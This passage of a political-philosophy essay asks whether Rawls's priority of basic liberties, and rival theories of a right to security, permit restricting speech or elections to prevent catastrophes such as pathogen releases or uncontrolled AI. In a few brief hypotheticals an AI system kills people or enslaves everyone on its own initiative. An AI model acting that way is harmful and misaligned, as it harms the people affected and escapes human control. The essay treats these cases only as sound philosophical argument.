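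Freeman surely doesn't intend that. One of the essay's examples of a wrong against the person is a swimming pool that malfunctions and drains while children are in it, severely injuring them. It counts as such a wrong because of what the children lost, even though somebody presumably built and sold the pool. By the same measure, a company that recklessly kills its customers, or people who have never heard of it, has violated a basic liberty. Regulators could still treat a faulty AI accounting program as an economic matter.

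Suppose the developers took every precaution they could think of, and their system still did something none of them intended. The system isn't a person with legal duties. On a strict reading of Rawls, even if the system killed as many people as the group with the virus, it would no more violate anyone's liberty than a landslide would.

The law can close most of this gap in advance. Rawls leaves the detailed content of each liberty to constitution-makers, legislatures and courts, who know much more about their society's circumstances than the parties in the original position do. These bodies could give developers a duty not to run certain kinds of system until they have passed certain tests. A developer who ran one untested would then breach a duty to everyone it endangered, regardless of anyone's intentions. Only harms that nobody could have foreseen would still fall outside the liberty,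 and these hardly matter for the priority rule, because a government could not have cited a danger it could not foresee as a reason for restricting anything.

If a few people used AI to enslave everyone else, they would violate the liberty of the person, since Rawls gives slavery as an example of such a violation. If an AI system did it on its own initiative, no human master would be to blame. But it would be perverse to tell people who could not leave their compounds or choose their work that their liberty was intact because no person was confining them. A defender of the view can again argue that a liberty exists only while public rules protect it. Once the system had destroyed those rules, its captives would have no liberty of the person in Rawls's sense, whoever was at fault.

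### Nickel's case for a longer list

Nickel agrees that people need protection from violence but thinks Rawls misclassifies it. Most modern bills of rights separately protect people against murder, torture, rape and other unjustified harm. Nickel calls these security rights and counts their omission among the most important gaps in Rawls's list. Putting them under "liberty and integrity of the person" creates an oddly mixed category, because a law against murder protects people from what others might do to them rather than directly leaving anyone free to do any particular thing.

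Rawls could not reply that the list is only for liberties in the strict sense, since it includes the right to a fair trial, which isn't one either. His recognition of a natural duty not to harm others is not enough. Nickel follows Hart in treating natural duties as standards for individuals, but governments also torture and kill people, and citizens need rights against them. Nickel would therefore give security its own heading. Rawls's list of primary goods, the things people need whatever their particular aims, would then have to include avoiding premature death, severe pain and loss of health.

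Nickel gives a good reason for adding these goods. People who don't want to be stabbed are thinking mainly of the pain and of dying, and hardly at all of their freedom of association. Defending security purely as a means to liberty, as Rawls does when he calls integrity a supporting liberty, therefore "puts the cart before the horse".

This is obviously correct as psychology, but it is less clear whether Rawls should accept it. As long as security counts because people need it to exercise the moral powers, we can weigh it against freedom of speech and conscience on common terms and say when a safety measure restricts those liberties too much. If avoiding death counts separately, we need some other way to judge how much liberty of conscience to give up for a given reduction in deaths, which is the sort of comparison Rawls was trying to avoid.

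### Probability in place of necessity

*What Are Basic Liberties?* criticizes Rawls's terms. On its reading, Rawls calls a liberty basic if people must have it to exercise the moral powers fully, and then ranks liberties by whether they are "more or less necessary". The paper objects that necessity doesn't come in degrees, since people either can do without a liberty or can't.

Requiring necessity also seems too demanding. The paper borrows an example from Samuel Arnold in which a law confines everyone to their own metropolitan area. With enough luck, every citizen might still develop a sense of justice and pursue a worthwhile life there, so the freedom to travel further is not strictly necessary. Most liberals would still insist that it is basic. Bodily integrity raises the same problem, because a state might repeal its laws against assault and, with extraordinary luck, nobody would be assaulted.

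The paper proposes to use probability instead. A liberty would be basic if, without it, the chance that people's moral powers would wither or fail to develop were above some threshold. Courts, legislatures and other institutions would set the threshold as they worked through actual cases, and theorists would revise their account in response. To settle a conflict between two basic liberties, one would compare the probabilities. Bodily integrity does very well by this test, because without laws against assault many people would almost certainly be dead, injured or too frightened to speak at a meeting.

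This makes the proposal attractive to someone defending measures against catastrophe, since their argument is already about probabilities, but the proposal is easy to misuse. The paper's probability is the chance of damage if people lack an entire liberty, such as all legal protection from assault. A government defending a ban on one article needs to know how much publishing it would raise the chance of a deadly release. That increase might be one in a million. Life without any law against killing would be unbearable, but that isn't evidence about whether this particular article is dangerous.

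The paper also acknowledges that its threshold test would not protect political satire, which any liberal would want to protect. If a state banned satire, people might still be able to express its content in plain language. If they couldn't, they would lose something other than reasoned argument. Either way, the ban would be unlikely to stunt anyone's moral powers. The paper therefore adds Rawls's principle of legitimacy, which requires political power to follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens can endorse as reasonable and rational people. A liberty also counts as basic if restricting it for reasons unconnected with the other liberties would breach this principle.

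The addition matters in emergencies because it makes cartoons about a government's pandemic policy an exercise of a basic liberty, so ministers who wanted to ban them would have to show that the ban really protects another basic liberty. Without the addition, ministers who disliked the cartoons could argue that they had no significance and that banning them might save a few lives by improving compliance.

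### Everyday deaths and the central range

Nickel, who also wants to add privacy and family life to the list of basic liberties, shares Rawls's worry that too long a list would weaken the protection it gives. People should be free to go about in a Tarzan suit, for instance, but a constitution needn't mention that freedom. Laws against violence and arbitrary arrest already protect the wearer from hostile neighbours and police officers, and voting rights help the wearer resist a ban. Nickel suggests listing a freedom separately only when such indirect protections are too weak for the threats it faces. Security easily meets this test because the indirect protections themselves depend on it.

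However, the list of basic liberties can also grow if an existing entry is read too broadly. If "integrity of the person" came to mean safety from anything that might injure the body, it would bear on almost every law, and judges would again have to balance speech against safety case by case. Rawls's treatment of property suggests a limit. He includes a right to hold personal property because people need some material independence to develop and exercise their moral powers. He leaves out rights to bequeath property and to own means of production because he doesn't think people need them for that purpose. By the same reasoning, integrity should include protection from murder and from reckless exposure to death, but not from every ordinary hazard, such as a slippery pavement.

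Even this narrow version seems to allow too much restriction. Murderers and drunk drivers violate people's integrity every day, whereas no total catastrophe has ever happened. If protecting integrity is a reason to restrict other liberties, a government could apparently order a nightly curfew to prevent stabbings, or confine people to their own towns to reduce road deaths. The distinction between liberty and its worth answered the similar objection about economic growth, but it doesn't answer this one, because a stabbing violates a basic liberty rather than reducing its worth.

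The best reply uses Rawls's idea that each liberty has a central range. A society must secure institutional protection of that range, which it can do without preventing every violation. In a country with an ordinary murder rate, the law forbids killing, the police investigate, the courts convict, and most people go to work and to political meetings without expecting anyone to attack them. The central range of bodily integrity is secure there, although some people are still murdered. A permanent curfew would severely restrict freedom of assembly to improve a protection that was already adequate, and Rawls denies that the scheme of liberties should maximize anything. Speed limits and breath tests differ from a curfew because they only regulate how people travel.

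A total catastrophe would destroy the central range of integrity for everyone, so it can justify restrictions that ordinary crime cannot, even though both threaten the same liberty. The reply also deals sensibly with extreme crime. If gangs killed so many people that citizens no longer dared to vote or testify, the central range would already be gone, and the government could take measures there that it could not take in a peaceful city.

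The reply is less helpful when protecting the central range of integrity would require restricting the central range of speech, for example by forbidding all public discussion of a dangerous technology. Rawls assumes that under reasonably favorable conditions a society can always secure both. If it can, the government must find a narrower measure. Otherwise, the conditions are arguably no longer favorable, and his theory offers much less guidance.

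Many possible disasters also fall between ordinary crime and a catastrophe that would end every liberty. A pathogen that killed a tenth of the population would probably leave the system of liberties standing, so the argument from the system's survival would not cover it, but it would be hard to claim that people's bodies had been adequately protected. On the integrity view, a government could restrict some publications to prevent such a plague, but not to prevent a year with unusually many murders. The limit of the central range lies somewhere between these two cases, and Rawls never says how many deaths it takes to reach it.

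## The view that security is a right of its own

Nickel wanted to give security a separate heading on Rawls's list. Other writers take it off the list and treat it either as a right on which all other rights depend or as the first task of any government. If they are correct, a government that bans the publication of a pathogen method can appeal directly to its citizens' right to security. Rawls's rule would instead require it to name a liberty that the ban protects.

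### Shue's argument

The best-known argument for a security right comes from the American philosopher Henry Shue, who wrote *Basic Rights* (1980) about world poverty and American foreign policy. Shue wanted to show that everyone has a right to subsistence, which includes adequate food, clean water and shelter. He began with physical security, a right that few people dispute, and asked what makes it basic, intending to apply the same reasoning to food. The part about security goes roughly like this:

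1. People enjoy a right only if their society guarantees them what the right is a right to, against standard threats.
2. A right is basic if nobody can enjoy any other right without it.
3. Nobody can fully enjoy any right if others can credibly threaten to kill, rape or beat them for trying to use it.
4. Physical security, the right not to suffer murder, torture, mayhem, rape or assault, is therefore a basic right.
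5. A society may sacrifice non-basic rights if that is necessary to secure a basic right, but may not sacrifice a basic right to secure a non-basic one.

The opening premise is more demanding than it looks. In a town where nobody has ever attacked a public speaker, but where the police would do nothing if someone did, people can speak safely only by luck, so they don't enjoy a right to speak. Shue supports the last step by arguing that giving up a basic right to gain another right is self-defeating, because people could not enjoy the right they gained.

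Shue allows that physical security may be desirable for its own sake, but his argument doesn't rely on this. Nickel's complaint that Rawls values security only as a means therefore applies to Shue too.

Shue thinks every basic right creates three duties: to avoid depriving people of what the right protects, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to aid those who cannot provide for themselves. Stopping a private group from building a pathogen would come under the duty to protect, so a state that only refrained from killing its citizens would not have done enough.

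However, the argument fits a total catastrophe less well than ordinary violence, because its third premise is about intimidation. A gang that beats people on their way to the polls takes away their vote as well as their safety, but a pathogen that somebody might release in ten years doesn't stop anyone from voting today. During the Cold War, hundreds of millions of people lived under the threat of nuclear war and still voted, published and worshipped as they chose. If nobody can enjoy any right without security against such a war, those people had no rights, which is hard to believe. A defender could correctly reply that the war would have ended all their rights had it come, but that is the earlier argument about the survival of the whole system of liberties, which doesn't need a separate right to security.

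It is also unclear whether a total catastrophe is a "standard threat". Shue asks a society to protect people only from threats that are ordinary and serious but can be remedied. Murder is clearly one of these, whereas no total catastrophe has ever happened. But if the limit is meant to excuse societies from what they cannot foresee or prevent, frequency shouldn't matter much. A danger that governments already plan for, and that a few people could cause with known equipment, seems standard enough. *Standard Threats*, an essay on how basic human rights are violated, argues that these rights mostly protect people from having risks imposed on them, and do not protect against harm as such. On that view, a company that runs an AI system it cannot control may wrong everyone it endangers, even if no one is harmed.

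### The liberties that Shue counts as equally basic

Shue (2020) argues in *Liberty*, a chapter in the reissued book, that political participation and some freedom of movement are basic for fundamentally the same reason that security is. A reader who stopped at the fifth step might miss this and conclude that security overrides every liberty. Shue is attacking the "trade-off" thesis, the idea that poor countries can probably feed their people only by giving up liberties. He observes that rulers of poor countries and supposed friends of liberty in rich ones had both come to accept it.

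Suppose a dictator keeps people safe and well fed, but they have no way to make the dictator continue. By Shue's definition, they don't have a right to security, because nobody has guaranteed it to them. A guarantee requires that they have some control over the institutions that protect them, so a government that abolishes participation to make people safer also abolishes their right to security.

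In an endnote to *Basic Rights*, Shue calls the enjoyment of basic rights "an all-or-nothing matter", because each is necessary to all the others. The permission in the fifth step therefore covers only non-basic rights. A government may stop a biologist from publishing a laboratory method if security requires it, but it may not cancel elections for the same reason.

How much this protects depends on which liberties are basic. The legal scholar Liora Lazarus (2025), in *El derecho a la seguridad en tiempos iliberales* ("The right to security in illiberal times"), quotes Shue's admission that although every liberty depends on security and subsistence, these depend on only some liberties. The other liberties could apparently be sacrificed. Even the basic ones may cover less than their names suggest. Reason's *Wrong about Rights*, a hostile review, points out that Shue defines freedom of movement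 in a way that doesn't rule out conscription or systematic controls on immigration and emigration. Presumably it wouldn't rule out a quarantine or a travel ban either.

Some critics deny that any right is basic in Shue's sense. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, counts Thomas Pogge among them. In an endnote, Shue discusses a counterexample from Mark Wicclair, in which a society protects its people from torture but does not guarantee them food. They seem able to enjoy one right without the other. A defender of Shue might answer that a starving person could be driven to accept torture in return for bread, so the protection is not secure. But this shows only that hunger makes the right less secure, not that hungry people have no right against torture.

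It is more plausible that people enjoy rights by degrees. A city with a few murders a year offers slightly less security than a city with none, and its citizens' other rights are slightly less secure as a result. But this weakens the fifth step, because a small reduction in danger may no longer be worth a large sacrifice of some non-basic right. We would have to weigh one against the other, and we could not do that using Shue's ranking alone.

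Another objection, from Woodward (2002) in *Shue on Basic Rights*, is that Shue's reasoning implies a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that follow from the same reasoning. This objection matters more for catastrophes than for the poverty Shue was writing about. National police forces might usually be enough against ordinary violence, but no single country can protect its citizens from a pathogen released abroad or a dangerous AI system trained abroad, so Woodward's conclusion is harder to avoid. A world government strong enough to stop every laboratory might also be strong enough to subjugate everyone permanently, with no free country left to oppose it. Treaties between states would create less of this danger but provide a weaker guarantee.

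### Waldron on what security is and how much priority it has

After the attacks of September 2001, many people proposed cutting back civil liberties to make everyone safer. Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers the reply that we should be braver and risk more to keep our rights. That reply is misconceived if rights are worth nothing without security, and Waldron uses Shue's analysis to examine whether this is so.

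In a later essay, *Safety and security*, Waldron argues that security need not have absolute priority, even if nobody can enjoy rights without it. One reason is that a necessary condition is worth meeting only if we have a practical chance of meeting the others. Waldron would need to start astronaut training now to visit the moon, but he has no reason to train because he will never go. His more important reason is that if we value security for the sake of rights, it would be perverse to put everything into security and nothing into the rights themselves.

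Both reasons apply to measures against a total catastrophe. Suppose a state could reduce the risk of extinction only by monitoring every conversation forever and imprisoning anyone who objected. It would meet one condition of liberty by making the others impossible to meet. Shue's argument then gives citizens no reason to accept the state's protection, even if it works perfectly. They might still have a reason to accept it, because they want to live. Waldron notes that people fight to survive long after they have lost any hope of a free life, and he thinks an account of security should respect this. But Rawls's rule excludes this kind of reason, since it concerns survival without liberty.

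Waldron also complains that people who talk of trading liberty for security almost never say what security is. The simplest answer, which he calls the "pure safety conception", is that people are more secure when they are less likely to be killed or injured. He accepts this as part of the concept but thinks it leaves out a lot. People who cower in sealed rooms all day may be very unlikely to die in an attack, but nobody would call them secure, because they have lost the careers, families and ordinary routines they wanted to protect.

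Fear matters too, and it doesn't always match the danger. Waldron imagines that Americans in 2006 feared terrorism as much as would have been reasonable in Israel at the time. Their government would be condescending if it ignored the fear, because people were really suffering from it. But if they could be calmed only by locking up every young Muslim man in their cities, giving in would be monstrous. Waldron doesn't resolve this, and says only that we should not define security narrowly to avoid the difficulty.

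People may be terrified of unfamiliar technologies that are harmless, such as a safe AI system, or relaxed about a laboratory that could kill them all. If fear counts as part of insecurity, a government could cite panic as a reason for restrictions and calm as evidence that none are needed. Rawls avoids this problem by requiring good evidence that public order is at risk, and a defender of the security right should require the same for any measure that restricts a basic liberty.

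Waldron adds that security involves assurance. Someone who survives months of terror by luck was not secure during those months, because people need to know in advance that they will be safe to make plans. He takes this from Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, who argued that expectations join the separate moments of a life into a whole. The need for assurance gives citizens a reason to want a stable system for preventing catastrophes rather than a series of lucky escapes. But no such system can reduce the risk to zero, so the assurance cannot amount to certainty.

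Waldron also includes the legal system among the routines that people want to keep secure. Police need a warrant to search a house, and people under arrest can see a lawyer and get an early hearing. If a government abolishes these protections to catch terrorists more easily, many people may feel that it has disrupted the way of life it claims to defend. The right to security therefore has a built-in limit, because arbitrary arrest is itself a kind of insecurity. But Waldron accepts that drastic changes to the legal system may sometimes be justified, and that people can still sensibly talk of trading some security in their liberties for some security in their lives.

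He is rightly suspicious of economists who call security a public good, one that everybody in a country enjoys if anybody does. National defence lets everyone live in a country that hasn't been attacked, but this doesn't show that everyone is equally safe. His criticism has less force against measures to prevent extinction, since any that succeeded would keep everyone from being killed. The burden of these measures could still fall on a few people, such as researchers who are forbidden to publish.

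### Lazarus's case for a narrow right

In *The Right to Security*, Lazarus (2015) accepts a right to security but wants it to be specific and narrow. She opposes treating it as a "meta-right" on which all other rights rest. In the 2025 article, she restates Shue's position as a duty on states to reduce the risk of future threats, and the fear that such threats would reasonably cause, until people can enjoy their other rights. She makes five objections to this position.

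The content of a right to security depends on forecasts of risk, which are often difficult to check and easy to exploit. The right may also duplicate all the others, since a right to whatever secures free speech is hard to tell apart from a right to free speech. It is unclear what could limit it. Basic rights should rest on values such as liberty, equality and dignity, but Shue treats security as a factual precondition for other rights. These problems make it likely that states will subordinate other rights to the security that was supposed to protect them.

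The objections about forecasts and limits are the most serious ones when the threat is a total catastrophe. A citizen can check the murder rate, but can hardly check a minister's estimate that a certain kind of AI research has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone. If security means reducing the chance of such an event, some further measure could always reduce it a little more.

The objection about values is weaker. Shue calls a right basic because people need it to enjoy other rights, not because other rights derive their value from it. Oxygen is basic to conversation in the same way. If conversation matters, so does having enough oxygen for it, and nobody thinks this reasoning confuses a fact with a value.

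Lazarus's political evidence is harder to dismiss. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele imprisoned 83,000 people under emergency laws, most of them alleged gang members who had not yet been tried. The murder rate fell sharply, and Bukele won a second term by a landslide despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election. He told the United Nations in 2024 that his government had really freed millions. The Belgian far-right party Vlaams Belang has campaigned to make security an "absolute right" in the constitution. In Italy, a member of the European Parliament for Fratelli d'Italia called security the first civil right because it makes all the others possible, which is nearly Shue's argument.

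One could reply that these politicians use only half of Shue's theory, because he counts participation as equally basic. Evading a limit on re-election therefore attacks a basic right, whatever happens to the murder rate. Lazarus could answer that the half about security will always be more popular. She notes that Otto Schily, Germany's interior minister after 2001, defended his anti-terrorism proposals by citing the jurist Josef Isensee, who had argued in the 1980s for a constitutional right to security. She doesn't think only the far right is responsible. Shortly after the 2001 attacks, the head of Amnesty International's American branch said that some would call security the most important right, because dead people can hardly exercise the others.

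She proposes instead that courts consider the rights of possible victims and the rights of people whom the state would coerce at the same time. She calls this approach "stereoscopic" and takes a 2006 German case as her model. A law that Schily promoted let the air force shoot down a plane that hijackers were about to use as a weapon, even with innocent passengers on board. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down. The court agreed that the state must protect people on the ground and has wide discretion in how to do so, but held that it may use only means that the constitution allows.

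The court declined, however, to decide whether people might ever have to sacrifice their lives if this were the only way to save the state and its legal order from destruction, because a hijacked plane was not an attack of that kind. A total catastrophe could be one, so even this ruling, a model of restraint, doesn't settle what a state may do when the constitution itself is about to disappear.

### The duty to protect life and catastrophic AI

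International human rights law has developed a narrower version of the security right, mostly by interpreting the right to life. The United Nations Human Rights Committee interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights. As Lazarus recounts, the committee did not mention an independent right to security in its 1982 comment on liberty and security. It did in its 2014 comment, where it said that states must protect people from foreseeable threats to life or bodily integrity, whether from officials or private persons, but that the right does not cover every risk to health. In a 2019 comment on the right to life, it said that states must take appropriate measures against all reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies.

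Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this duty already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the danger of human extinction. Their main difficulty is expert disagreement about how likely extinction is, so they rely on the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone preventive measures when delay might lead to serious and irreversible harm. They argue that this is now a general principle of international law, that it extends to existential risks, and that the right to life gives it effect by requiring states to act.

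The argument fits the committee's language about foreseeable threats well, but fits the case law of the European Court of Human Rights less well. In Osman v United Kingdom (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, and the family argued that the police should have prevented it. The court held that police can have a duty to protect someone, but only if they knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate" risk to the life of one or more identified people, and that the duty must not impose an impossible burden. It found that the police had not breached this duty. A possible AI disaster looks very different, because it is some years away and threatens everyone rather than particular people.

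Druzin and colleagues can reply that Osman was about when the police must step in to protect a particular person, whereas they ask governments to pass general laws. It would be strange if a state had to protect one family from one gunman but had no duty to prevent the deaths of everyone. Still, their argument relies heavily on the precautionary principle, and they acknowledge that its exact legal contours are disputed.

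Even if they are right about the duty, it doesn't follow that a state may restrict basic liberties to fulfil it. A law that requires a company to test a model before running it limits the company's business, but freedom to run a business is not on Rawls's list of basic liberties. A ban on publishing research would restrict freedom of speech, which is on the list, so it would need a further argument. The precautionary principle can also be used to argue against drastic controls, because they could lead to permanent subjugation, which is irreversible too.

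Lazarus warns that a duty to protect people always has a "coercive sting", because the state can usually protect one person only by coercing another. She criticizes the European Court's judgment in Tagayeva v Russia (2017), which concerned the siege of a school in Beslan, for coming close to requiring states to use lethal force preventively. The temptation to overreach would be greater in a catastrophe, because the number of lives at stake could make almost any coercion look small. This gives legislatures a reason to state precisely, before an emergency begins, which activities the duty covers.

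### Security as the first task of government

In the mid-seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes made security the purpose of political life. He argued that people give up their natural liberty and obey a sovereign to be safe from one another and from outsiders. Waldron finds it odd that Hobbes, a great analyst of concepts, says so little about what security means. Hobbes comes closest to a definition in *The Elements of Law*, where people are secure when the sovereign's power could deter anyone whose violence against them they can foresee.

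Deterrence is a poor defence against some total catastrophes. The sovereign cannot deter a group that wants to kill everyone, including its own members, and punishment may not deter an AI system. By Hobbes's definition, nobody is secure as long as such attackers might get the means to act. A Hobbesian sovereign would have to control those means, which requires far more power over laboratories, computers and publications than threatening murderers does. Since Hobbes lets the sovereign judge which doctrines endanger peace, he would not object in principle to a ban on publishing. He also does not reserve a list of liberties that the sovereign must respect, although he does say that safety means living as happily as possible, not merely surviving.

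Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), a posthumous collection of essays on politics, adopts Hobbes's starting point but not his conclusion. For Williams, the "first political question" is how to secure order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation. It comes first because a society has to answer it before it can answer, or even ask, any other. Governments also have to keep answering it all the time.

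Williams limits the emergency powers that this seems to license by requiring a state to also justify its power to each person it rules. He says that a state which terrorizes some of its subjects has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. A justification also doesn't count if people accept it only because of the power it is supposed to justify. A government that censored all doubts about a danger, then cited the public's agreement that the danger was grave, would fail this test. Williams doesn't say which liberties a government must leave alone, and he thinks the answer varies with historical circumstances.

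In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2022), Ross Mittiga distinguishes foundational legitimacy, which depends on whether a government can keep its citizens safe, from contingent legitimacy, which depends on whether it also respects things like democracy and individual rights. A government can normally have both, but they can conflict in an emergency. He thinks safety may then have to come first, as when governments limited movement and association during the Covid-19 pandemic. Since climate change is a graver threat, he argues, legitimacy might require authoritarian measures against it as well. His examples include censoring climate denial, barring candidates with ties to polluting industries from public office, and letting an institution overturn popular votes against a carbon tax.

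Mittiga presents the argument as a warning that societies that want to keep their democracies should deal with climate change before such measures become necessary. He does not recommend them as a first choice. His reasoning can be applied just as easily to a pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system, but it has two weaknesses in those cases.

It is doubtful that the measures would work. People who cannot criticize a government also cannot tell it that it has misjudged a danger. If critics of the health ministry cannot report laboratory accidents, the ministry may be slow to learn that its safeguards have failed. Censorship might still help in some cases, but anyone who restricts liberty for safety has to show that the restriction would help.

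Mittiga's argument also doesn't show that safety takes priority over democracy whenever they conflict, even if no government can be legitimate without keeping people reasonably safe. Similarly, a necessary condition of enjoying rights doesn't have absolute priority over those rights. A government that fails badly enough on either safety or democracy might be illegitimate. The argument is most convincing when the alternative is the collapse of the state, since no democratic rights would survive that. But in that case, a Rawlsian could defend the restriction as a way of protecting liberty.

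### How these views differ from Rawls's rule

All of these theories could allow a narrow ban on publishing the pathogen method if the danger was real and nothing milder would work. Rawls could also accept the ban, but he would justify it by the liberties it protects. The views differ in other cases.

If an AI system killed people although nobody directed it and its developers broke no duty, the deaths would violate nobody's liberty on a strict reading of Rawls. Shue holds that people are entitled to protection from serious and preventable threats, so he can treat the system as he would treat a gang. Because he also counts subsistence as a basic right, his view can cover a volcanic winter that left everyone hungry while the courts stayed open. On that view, a state could restrict non-basic rights to prevent such a famine. Rawls could allow this only if he put his unformulated principle of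 basic needs ahead of the liberties.

Suppose a religious movement preaches that humanity should make way for machines. It plans no violence, but the government fears that a convert might one day build a system to bring this about, and wants to ban the preaching. Rawls would protect the preaching, as he protects people who argue for revolution without inciting imminent violence. Shue would protect it less. His arguments for participation and movement do not obviously extend to such preaching, so the fifth step would permit a ban if it were really necessary for security. Lazarus would have a court weigh the preachers' rights against the danger. The court would probably reject a ban based on so remote a risk, but Rawls did not want liberty of conscience to depend on such weighing. Hobbes would leave the decision to the sovereign.

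The ordering is different for elections. Suppose a parliament has halted the training of the most powerful AI models and wants to postpone the next election for ten years because the opposition has promised to lift the halt. Shue would refuse, since citizens who cannot remove their government have lost the guarantee that makes their security a right. Mittiga might allow the delay if it were the only way to keep people safe. Rawls accepts a bill of rights as a limit on political liberty, but citizens with a bill of rights can still vote out their government. Postponing the election would take this power from them for a decade, and voting is surely within the central range of political liberty. In the lecture, Rawls says lawmakers should preserve that range "so far as possible", so they would at least have to try something milder first, such as requiring a two-thirds majority to lift the halt.

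## The view that danger alone is not enough

Rawls's lecture also gives a blunter answer to the parliament that wants to postpone the election. Americans voted in 1862 and 1864, during a civil war that could have destroyed their state. Rawls grants that holding those elections was dangerous, but he doesn't think the danger was a reason to stop them. On the strictest reading of his rule, no danger, however great, is enough by itself to justify restricting political liberty. The government must also show that free institutions can no longer function.

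*A Theory of Justice* contains a milder version of this view, which is mostly about evidence.

### Evidence that everyone can accept

In section 34, Rawls argues that a government may limit liberty of conscience to protect public order only when the harm is "reasonably certain or imminent". A merely possible harm is not enough, and in some cases neither is a probable one. The government must show that the harm meets this standard by ordinary observation and common ways of reasoning, including scientific methods where these are not controversial. If it relied on evidence that only some citizens recognized, it would privilege their views, and nobody in the original position would agree to that.

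Rousseau refused to tolerate religions that teach that there is no salvation outside the church, because he thought people could not live in peace with neighbours they believed were damned. Rawls replies that this was psychological speculation and that experience has not borne it out. Rawls objects more strongly to Aquinas, who defended the death penalty for heretics by arguing that corrupting the faith is worse than forging money. That premise was a matter of faith, so experience could not refute it as it could Rousseau's claim about public order.

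Forecasts of catastrophe are more like Rousseau's claim, since evidence can count for or against them. But Rawls also wants "common experience" to establish the harm, and nobody has experience of a total catastrophe. Taken literally, this would rule out every preventive measure that restricts liberty of conscience. A more sensible requirement is common experience of the steps that would lead to the catastrophe. Epidemiologists know a good deal about how viruses spread and how laboratories leak, so a government could make much of its case against a pathogen in terms that everyone accepts. This would be harder if the case relied on a theoretical argument that experts dispute, as some forecasts about AI do.

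The firearms statute seems more permissive because it can punish people who have done nothing wrong. But the sects in that example are already arming themselves, so anyone can see the danger.

### Clear and present danger

In the lecture, Rawls applies a stricter standard to restrictions on political speech, and he develops it by criticizing a test from American law. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes asked whether a speaker's words created "a clear and present danger" of evils that Congress had a right to prevent. Holmes had taken the idea from the law of criminal attempts, which deals with people who set out to commit a crime but don't complete it. Rawls thinks borrowing it was a mistake because it makes courts ask how dangerous a speech is and ignore what political speech is for.

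The case of Eugene Debs shows how a speaker can be imprisoned because he might convince his listeners. Debs, who had run for president four times as a socialist, gave a speech saying that the master class had declared the First World War for its own ends and that workers had everything to lose by it. He did not urge violence. Holmes nevertheless upheld a ten-year prison sentence, because the speech was meant to obstruct recruiting and probably would.

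*On "Clear and Present Danger"* finds a similar problem in Holmes's dissent in a later case, where he also compared free speech to a market in which ideas compete for acceptance. If the feared harm would come from people accepting an idea, the danger test closes the market just when the idea is gaining support.

Justice Louis Brandeis improved the test in 1927. He argued that a danger justifies repression only if it is so imminent that there is no time for full discussion, and that otherwise the remedy for a bad argument is a better one. Rawls admires this opinion because Brandeis understood why a democracy needs political speech.

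The U.S. Supreme Court dropped the requirement of imminence in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), which upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The Court adopted a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who had heard the appeal. Courts were to ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified as much interference with speech as was necessary to avoid the danger. The government did not have to wait "until the putsch is about to be executed".

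### Why Rawls rejects Hand's formula

Most people would use something like Hand's formula to decide whether to insure a house. Rawls calls it a maxim of decision theory. He thinks it suits a constitutional doctrine that justifies every decision by the net sum of social advantages. Under such a doctrine, free speech is one good to weigh among many, so a remote evil can justify censorship if it is large and likely enough, and insisting that the evil be imminent seems irrational. But the priority of liberty was supposed to keep the basic liberties out of this kind of weighing.

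A total catastrophe makes the problem worse, because its gravity is so great that even a tiny probability might outweigh a speaker's freedom.

The *Dennis* opinion already shows this tendency. The Supreme Court said that the revolutionaries' chance of success was not the criterion, since even a doomed uprising would do enough damage for Congress to prevent it. Yet in the same opinion it adopted Hand's formula, which is supposed to discount an evil by its improbability. Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result, pointed out that judges could not predict how well Communist propaganda would work or when the party might strike, and concluded that they should not apply the clear and present danger test to such a conspiracy. But Hand's formula requires much the same prediction. If nobody can estimate the probability, a court that uses the formula must rely mostly on the gravity of the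 evil, and will probably side with the government.

### Emergencies and constitutional crises

Brandeis said that a state might restrict speech to protect itself from destruction or from serious political, economic or moral injury. Rawls finds this too loose and instead distinguishes an emergency from a constitutional crisis. An emergency involves a present or foreseeable threat of serious injury, perhaps even of the destruction of the state. In a constitutional crisis, free political institutions "cannot effectively operate or take the required measures to preserve themselves".

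Rawls argues that only a constitutional crisis can justify restricting political speech, because any such restriction suspends democracy at least in part. The suspension must be more or less temporary, and its sole purpose must be to preserve democratic institutions and other basic liberties. A country at war is in an emergency, but it is not in a constitutional crisis if its legislature can still meet, raise an army and question ministers. Rawls thinks the United States has never had a constitutional crisis, even during the Civil War. He suspects that a country with strong democratic traditions need never have one unless an outside power overwhelms it. He admits that he has no systematic account of the distinction between an emergency and a constitutional crisis, and relies on our ability to recognize it in particular cases.

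Rawls's hardest example is nuclear disarmament. A democracy in a military rivalry with an autocracy considers renouncing the use of nuclear weapons because their use is inhumane, and unilaterally reducing its arsenal in the hope that its rival will follow. Rawls concedes that this could be highly dangerous. He says the danger is what citizens most need to discuss, and that it has no bearing on whether they may discuss the idea freely or on whether the government must carry out their decision once it is properly made.

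The opposition's promise to lift the halt on training powerful AI models is a proposal of the same kind. On Rawls's view, citizens may argue for it, vote for it and have it carried out, even if the government sincerely believes that it could kill everyone. This is a demanding view of self-government, particularly since a mistake would also kill people in other countries who had no vote. Rawls's doctrine covers only whether the government may silence the debate, so the decision to lift the halt could still be a grave wrong to those people.

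### The two final conditions

Rawls thinks the phrase "clear and present danger" is best abandoned. If we insist on keeping it, he says, we must add two conditions. The threatened evil must be the loss of freedom of thought or of other basic liberties, including the fair value of the political liberties (citizens' roughly equal chance to influence politics, whatever their wealth). Restricting speech must also be the only way to prevent that loss.

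A total catastrophe easily meets the condition about the kind of evil, since it would end every basic liberty. The other condition is much harder to meet. A government that wanted to ban a movement opposed to its biosecurity laws would have to show that nothing else would work, not just that a ban would be cheaper or quicker than guarding laboratories, controlling dangerous materials and answering the movement's arguments.

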